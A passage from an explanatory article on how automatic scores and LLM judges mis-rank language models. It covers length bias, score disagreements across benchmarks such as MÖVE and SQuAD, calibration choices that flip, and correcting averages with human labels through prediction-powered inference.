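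| BERTScore precision, rescaled | 16.7, 27.1 | 9.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7, 21.8 | 12.3 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 28.6, 29.2 | 4.7 |

Raw BERTScore F1 is only 1 to 3 points above the floor, so an answer to a different question would score nearly as high as an apparently good result of 86. Rescaling is meant to put unrelated text near 0. It widens the gap but leaves the floor at 13.8, probably because the best of many replies will resemble almost any short answer a little.

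Krishnappa and colleagues measure how well a score separates two groups with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. A $d$ of 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Cosine similarity separates real pairs from random ones with a $d$ of about 2, but its $d$ between any two models is below 0.1. BERTScore precision separates real pairs from random ones less well, with a $d$ of about 0.8, but its $d$ between models is as high as 0.63, so it looks like the score to use for ranking them.

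BERTScore precision ranks the models almost exactly by answer length. Qwen2.5-7B, which averages 11.9 words, comes first, and the two models that write more than 32 words come last. The reference replies average 19 words, and precision falls when an answer contains words that the reply doesn't cover. The researchers therefore fitted a regression of score on word count to all the answers and compared the models' residuals. After this adjustment, the largest gap between models on BERTScore precision was only 0.09, down from 0.63, and on BERTScore F1 it was 0.11, down from 0.53. MoverScore's largest gap hardly changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, but MoverScore is only moderately good at telling real pairs from random ones.

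When three LLM judges rated relevance, meaning how directly an answer addresses the question, they instead favoured the models that wrote more, with a $d$ of up to 0.40 to 0.57 depending on the judge. When they rated how well an answer reflects the replies, no two models were more than 0.16 apart. A user would therefore pick the tersest model based on BERTScore precision and a wordy one based on the relevance ratings, although neither result is good evidence of quality.

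Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that scores which recognise real answers well are poor at ranking models. They attribute this tradeoff to the scores themselves because every score graded the same answers. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports because, as they acknowledge, they have no independent ranking of the five models. The models are similar in size and may be equally good, in which case cosine similarity is right to show no difference between them. The judges also separated the models only weakly, which is consistent with this explanation. Settling the question would require testing the scores on models known to differ in quality.

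### Fifteen models with a known gap

A benchmark of Colombian law comes close to providing such a gap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 written-answer questions, all reviewed by legal experts. Multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. The paper graded written answers mainly with Ragas' answer correctness, which is three quarters claim F1 and one quarter embedding similarity, and averaged the scores of two judges. These are five of the 15 models.

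| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | BERTScore F1 | Ragas answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 0.712 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.859 | 0.717 | 0.451 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.408 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.340 |
| Nova Lite 1.0 | 0.584 | 0.700 | 0.309 |

BERTScore puts all 15 models between 0.699 and 0.717, and here the narrow range can't be explained by the models being similar. Qwen2.5 72B ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro on BERTScore, although it scored 23 points lower on the multiple-choice questions and its written answers were correct much less often. BERTScore still carries some information about how the models rank, since its rank correlation with answer correctness is about 0.68 in the published averages.

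The ranking by answer correctness has better support. It agrees closely with the ranking by multiple-choice accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.94). The researchers also had GPT-5.4 grade the answers to 350 of the questions by a different method, which used a list of core ideas for each reference and checked every law or ruling the answer cited. The two methods ranked the models almost identically (0.97), although their scores for single answers correlated at only 0.56. A legal team then graded 323 of the same answers without seeing the judge's marks or the models' names. The team's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the judge's.

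The judge's marks were much too low. On a scale of 1 to 5, it gave an average of 2.32 where the legal team gave 2.85, and it rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, against the team's 41.8%. These errors largely cancel when models are compared, although they were not equal across models. The judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the models under test, but it marked its own answers down by more than the others' (0.70 points too low, against an average of 0.48). For the other models, its average error ranged from 1.04 points too strict to 0.36 points too generous, though some of that range is chance, since each model had only about 21 graded answers. The order held up because the best and worst models are far apart, and errors of this size could easily reorder models of similar quality.

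Models that wrote longer answers had higher answer correctness (a rank correlation of 0.78), the opposite of the pattern for BERTScore precision on Reddit. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5. Manrique and colleagues attribute the correlation to stronger models writing more and to the score crediting the additional correct content. The multiple-choice results support this explanation, because they rank the models in nearly the same order and length plays no part in picking an option. Removing the effect of length by regression, as on Reddit, would here have removed much of a real difference between models. The adjustment is therefore useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't recover the true ranking by itself.

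### Rankings that depend on the score

When two scores rank models differently, the errors of at least one score must differ between models. In MÖVE, the German benchmark by Dalerci and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 ranks first of 39 models both for summaries overall and on Ragas' factual correctness, but 16th on BERTScore. GPT-OSS 120B ranks second on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore.

Length again explains why the two scores disagree. BERTScore fell as summaries got longer relative to the reference (a rank correlation of −0.37), while factual correctness showed no such relation. The researchers noticed that the judge condensed a long summary into about as many claims as a short one, which removes padding before the F1 is computed. The two scores disagree only on six models whose summaries average more than three times the length of the reference, and they rank the other 33 consistently.

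It isn't clear which score ranks those six correctly. A summary three times as long as the reference may be accurate but still bad, so BERTScore's penalty may be fair there, though the same penalty on a correct answer to a factual question usually isn't. Being first overall doesn't settle it, because the overall score averages four scores, including these two. Rankings in MÖVE also change with the texts, even when the same score is used. Mistral Small 3.1 ranks first on two of the four summary datasets and 27th on a third, which contains Swiss court decisions.

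Sometimes a single system accounts for most of the disagreement between scores and human preferences. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares how systems are ranked by human preferences and by their scores on ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of long answers. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the correlation between the two rankings markedly, to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the comparisons where experts agreed. A correlation across systems has only one data point per system, so a single misjudged system can change it a lot. The correlation is also the wrong summary for a user choosing between that system and another.

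### Partial credit and the SQuAD reversal

Exact match put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on SQuAD 2.0, but the judge used by Sekharan and colleagues put Claude ahead. The details of their grading make this reversal less clear. About half of the benchmark's questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should decline to answer those. On the answerable questions, Claude gave 888 answers that matched no reference, and Gemini gave 599. The judge awarded these answers an average of 0.86 points for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, so Claude gained more mainly because it had more rejected answers to regrade.

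| Grading of the 10,000 questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 85.21 | 86.66 |
| Judge compares with references, partial credit | 92.81 | 91.67 |
| Judge compares with references, only scores of 0.95 or more count | 88.36 | 89.13 |
| Judge compares with the passage, partial credit | 97.96 | 98.02 |

Gemini leads again in the third row, which is derived from the published distribution of the judge's scores. More than half of Claude's rejected answers, 493 of 888, scored between 0.80 and 0.94. The judge's instructions assign this range to answers that largely agree with a reference but have a meaningful omission or addition. Claude's lead therefore depends on giving such answers most of a point. When the judge checked the answers against the passage instead, it accepted nearly all of them, including over 90% of the answers to questions labeled unanswerable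 in SQuAD. The two models were practically tied on this check.

Sekharan and colleagues also trained three open-weight models on 87,000 SQuAD examples. All three then beat both Claude and Gemini on exact match, with Llama 3.3 70B scoring 94.24, Llama 3 8B 90.94 and gpt-oss-20b 87.47. Some of the gain presumably comes from learning the annotators' habits, which lowers a model's strict error without improving its comprehension. The judge never graded these models' answers, so their error rates are not directly comparable with those of Claude and Gemini.

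Arithmetic can settle part of the ranking, because the judge could only have added to a model's exact match score. If answers were judged against the references, Llama 3.3 70B would have kept its lead, since its exact match score already exceeds Claude's judged score of 92.81. Llama 3 8B had 309 wrong or unmatched answers to answerable questions, so its judged score would have been between 90.94 and 94.03, a range that includes Claude's score. The possible range for gpt-oss-20b is wider. If answers were judged against the passage, where Claude and Gemini reach 98, even the 70B model's lead is uncertain. Sekharan and colleagues did not compare the judge's decisions with those of people, and they recommend using it to find answers that deserve a closer look.

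### A choice that flipped with the labels

Unequal grading errors can distort any comparison that uses a benchmark's grades, including one made to choose a method. Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions from three benchmarks and state the probability that each answer was right. Models often state probabilities that are too high, so developers try different rules for adjusting them, such as fitting a curve to past results or using one constant for all answers. They keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

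In a pilot study, researchers used exact match to choose rules for adjusting models' probabilities, then tested the chosen rules on 141 new answers that people had graded. When answers were scored by exact match, the rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the unadjusted probabilities. When the same answers and probabilities were scored against the human grades, the rules worsened it by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). A system that shows users only answers with a probability of at least 0.8 would have shown 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 under the rules, and would have held back only 7.8 more wrong ones.

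An identity explains the flip. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the probabilities that two rules assign to answer $i$, $s_i$ the grader's score and $y_i$ the human verdict. Let $\Delta_s$ be the Brier score of rule $u$ minus that of rule $v$ when the grader supplies the outcomes, and $\Delta_y$ the same difference with human verdicts. Over $n$ answers,

$$\Delta_s-\Delta_y=-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i}(u_i-v_i)(s_i-y_i).$$

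A grading error shifts the comparison between two rules in proportion to the gap between their probabilities for that answer, and it favours the rule whose probability is closer to the mistaken grade. For example, the models' unadjusted probability for one correct answer was 1.00, and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. Under the human verdict, their squared errors are 0 and 0.078, so the unadjusted probability scores better. Exact match rejected the answer, which changed the squared errors to 1 and 0.518 and made the adjusted rule score better. The comparison moved by 0.56, as the identity predicts. Exact match's only errors in this pilot were rejections of correct answers, so they all favoured the rule that gave the lower probability.

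Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 255 new questions. By the human grades, the chosen rule was again worse than the unadjusted probabilities, but only by 0.017, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.060. So human grading can reverse the choice, though the harm is probably smaller than the pilot suggested.

The identity also shows why a grader's average error is a poor guide to whether its rankings are reliable. The researchers made 48 comparisons, each between two rules on one group of answers, and counted how often a judge's consistent errors pushed the comparison away from the human result. This happened in 29 of the 48 for a judge that graded on a five-point scale, and in 4 for a judge that only picked a type of error from a list, which a fixed table then turned into a score. In one group, the five-point judge's errors led to the wrong rule being chosen. When the researchers shuffled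 the same errors among similar answers, the wrong rule was chosen in only 8.2% of the shuffles, so the original mistake came from which particular answers the errors fell on.

### What a significance test covers

Papers that compare models often add a significance test, but the test covers only sampling error. It estimates whether the same grader would rank the models in the same order on another set of questions from the same source. It would not reveal a grader's bias toward short answers, for example, because the bias would affect those questions too.

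The terse model scores 0.73 and the wordy model 0.52. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.009 if the grader marks each answer right or wrong. The gap is more than 22 standard errors, so any significance test would declare the terse model better, even though it is the worse one. Adding questions makes this mistake look more certain, because sampling error shrinks while bias stays the same. The Reddit study had so many questions that even tiny differences between models were significant, so Krishnappa and colleagues report the size of each difference and treat significance only as a basic check.

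A statistical test is still useful for deciding when not to rank models. Manrique and colleagues tested every pair of models on the written legal answers and found groups they could not tell apart, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at the top. In MÖVE, the top seven models at extracting topics from a text are statistically indistinguishable. Calling one of them the best would be unjustified even if the grader made no errors.

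Methods that reduce the number of reference answers needed also leave the bias in place. In tests on 23 datasets, the method by Durmazkeser and colleagues found the highest-scoring model with up to 81.8% fewer references. It selects the questions on which the leading models' answers differ most, as measured by the same score that will grade them. If that score is token F1, a short answer and a long one with the same content are rated as very different, so the method may select some questions on which the models agree in substance.

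### Correcting the average with human labels

Benchmark developers can measure a grader's bias by having people label a random sample of the answers. If the grader has scored 5,000 answers from the wordy model and people label 200 of them, the labels will on average be 0.33 higher than the grader's scores for the same answers. Adding this difference to the grader's average of 0.52 gives 0.85, the true share of correct answers. For the terse model, the difference is 0.07, which raises the average from 0.73 to 0.80, so the wordy model correctly ranks first.

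The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty, because the difference is estimated from only 200 answers. For the wordy model, the corrected average has a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.5 points for an estimate from the 200 labels alone. The automatic scores make the estimate less precise here because the grader rejects so many correct answers.

A better estimate gives the automatic scores a weight $w$ that depends on how well they predict the labels. With $L$ labelled answers and $U$ unlabelled ones, it is

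$$\hat p = \frac{w}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} s_i+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(y_i-w\,s_i).$$

With $w=0$ this is the average of the labels alone, and with $w=1$ it is the full correction. Any fixed $w$ gives the right answer on average, so the user can choose the $w$ that gives the least uncertainty. The table gives the standard errors in points for the two models, with 200 labels each.

| Model | Labels alone | Full correction, $w=1$ | Best weight |
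|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 ($w=0.66$) |
| Wordy | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 ($w=0.27$) |

For the wordy model, adding 5,000 automatic scores at the best weight reduces the variance of the labels-only estimate by about 15%, roughly as much as adding 35 labels would. For the terse model, the reduction with the same grader is 56%.

Even with the best weight, the models are hard to separate. Their true gap is 5 points, and the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points with labels alone and 3.0 points with the automatic scores added. For a 5-point gap to be significant at the usual 5% level, people would have to label about 440 answers per model without the automatic scores, or about 280 with them. Those numbers are modest for a benchmark that has already collected its questions, and the resulting ranking puts the better model first, unlike the automatic ranking.

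Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparisons between two systems, using machine translation as the test case. They replace $y_i$ with the difference between people's scores for the two systems on the same input, and $s_i$ with the difference between the automatic scores. If there are many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones, the share of human labels that the automatic score saves is

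$$\operatorname{Corr}(\text{human difference},\ \text{automatic difference})^2.$$

A correlation of 0.63 therefore saves about 40% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.3 saves 9%. Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems and propose using the average to choose between automatic scores. Squaring the correlation discards its sign, so a score that tends to be higher for the worse system would still save labels, although it would be useless for ranking on its own. The human and automatic scores can use different scales. In six sets of translation data, having people grade both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using different inputs for each.

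The savings may be small in practice. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and of answers to search questions from the MS MARCO benchmark. Their correction reduced the cost of human grading by only 7% to 13%, and they proved that no unbiased method could do better with the same scores and judgments.

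Data from Chaganty and colleagues also show that a metric can score individual answers poorly and still rank systems fairly well. On MS MARCO, ROUGE-L agreed well with people on the order of the systems, but for one system's individual answers the correlation was only 0.31. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 56.0% were correct but had a ROUGE-L below 0.5, while only 1.3% were wrong and scored above 0.5. Nearly all the errors were therefore correct answers with low scores, and they must have affected the systems similarly enough to cancel out in the ranking. Chaganty and colleagues warn that this agreement can break down once developers use the score as a target. They cite a series of summarisation contests in which systems caught up with people on ROUGE while hardly improving in human evaluations.

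The savings are also limited by disagreement among the people who label. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the automatic score and the judgment that people would reach on average. Let $\gamma$ be the variance that comes from annotators disagreeing about the same answer, divided by the variance in quality between answers. The number of labels needed without the automatic score, divided by the number needed with it, is

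$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}.$$

For correctness on MS MARCO, $\gamma$ was 0.95. A perfect automatic score, with $\rho=1$, would only halve the number of labels needed, because it can't predict differences between annotators. Clearer instructions or an easier task for the annotators can help as much as a better score. For summaries, measuring how much people had to edit the text to fix it led to about a third as much disagreement as a rating scale, but it cost $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

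To get more from an imperfect judge, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses the judge's labels only where a trained classifier predicts that the judge will agree with people. The paper applies this method to about 55,000 human comparisons between chatbots. GPT-5.2, the judge, picked the same winner as people in 68.34% of them.

None of these corrections can improve on the labels. If people label whether an answer agrees with the reference, the corrected average estimates agreement with the reference, and a model that gives correct answers missing from the references will still score too low. To rank models by factual correctness, it is better to spend the budget having people check a few hundred answers against the facts than having them compare several thousand with a reference.
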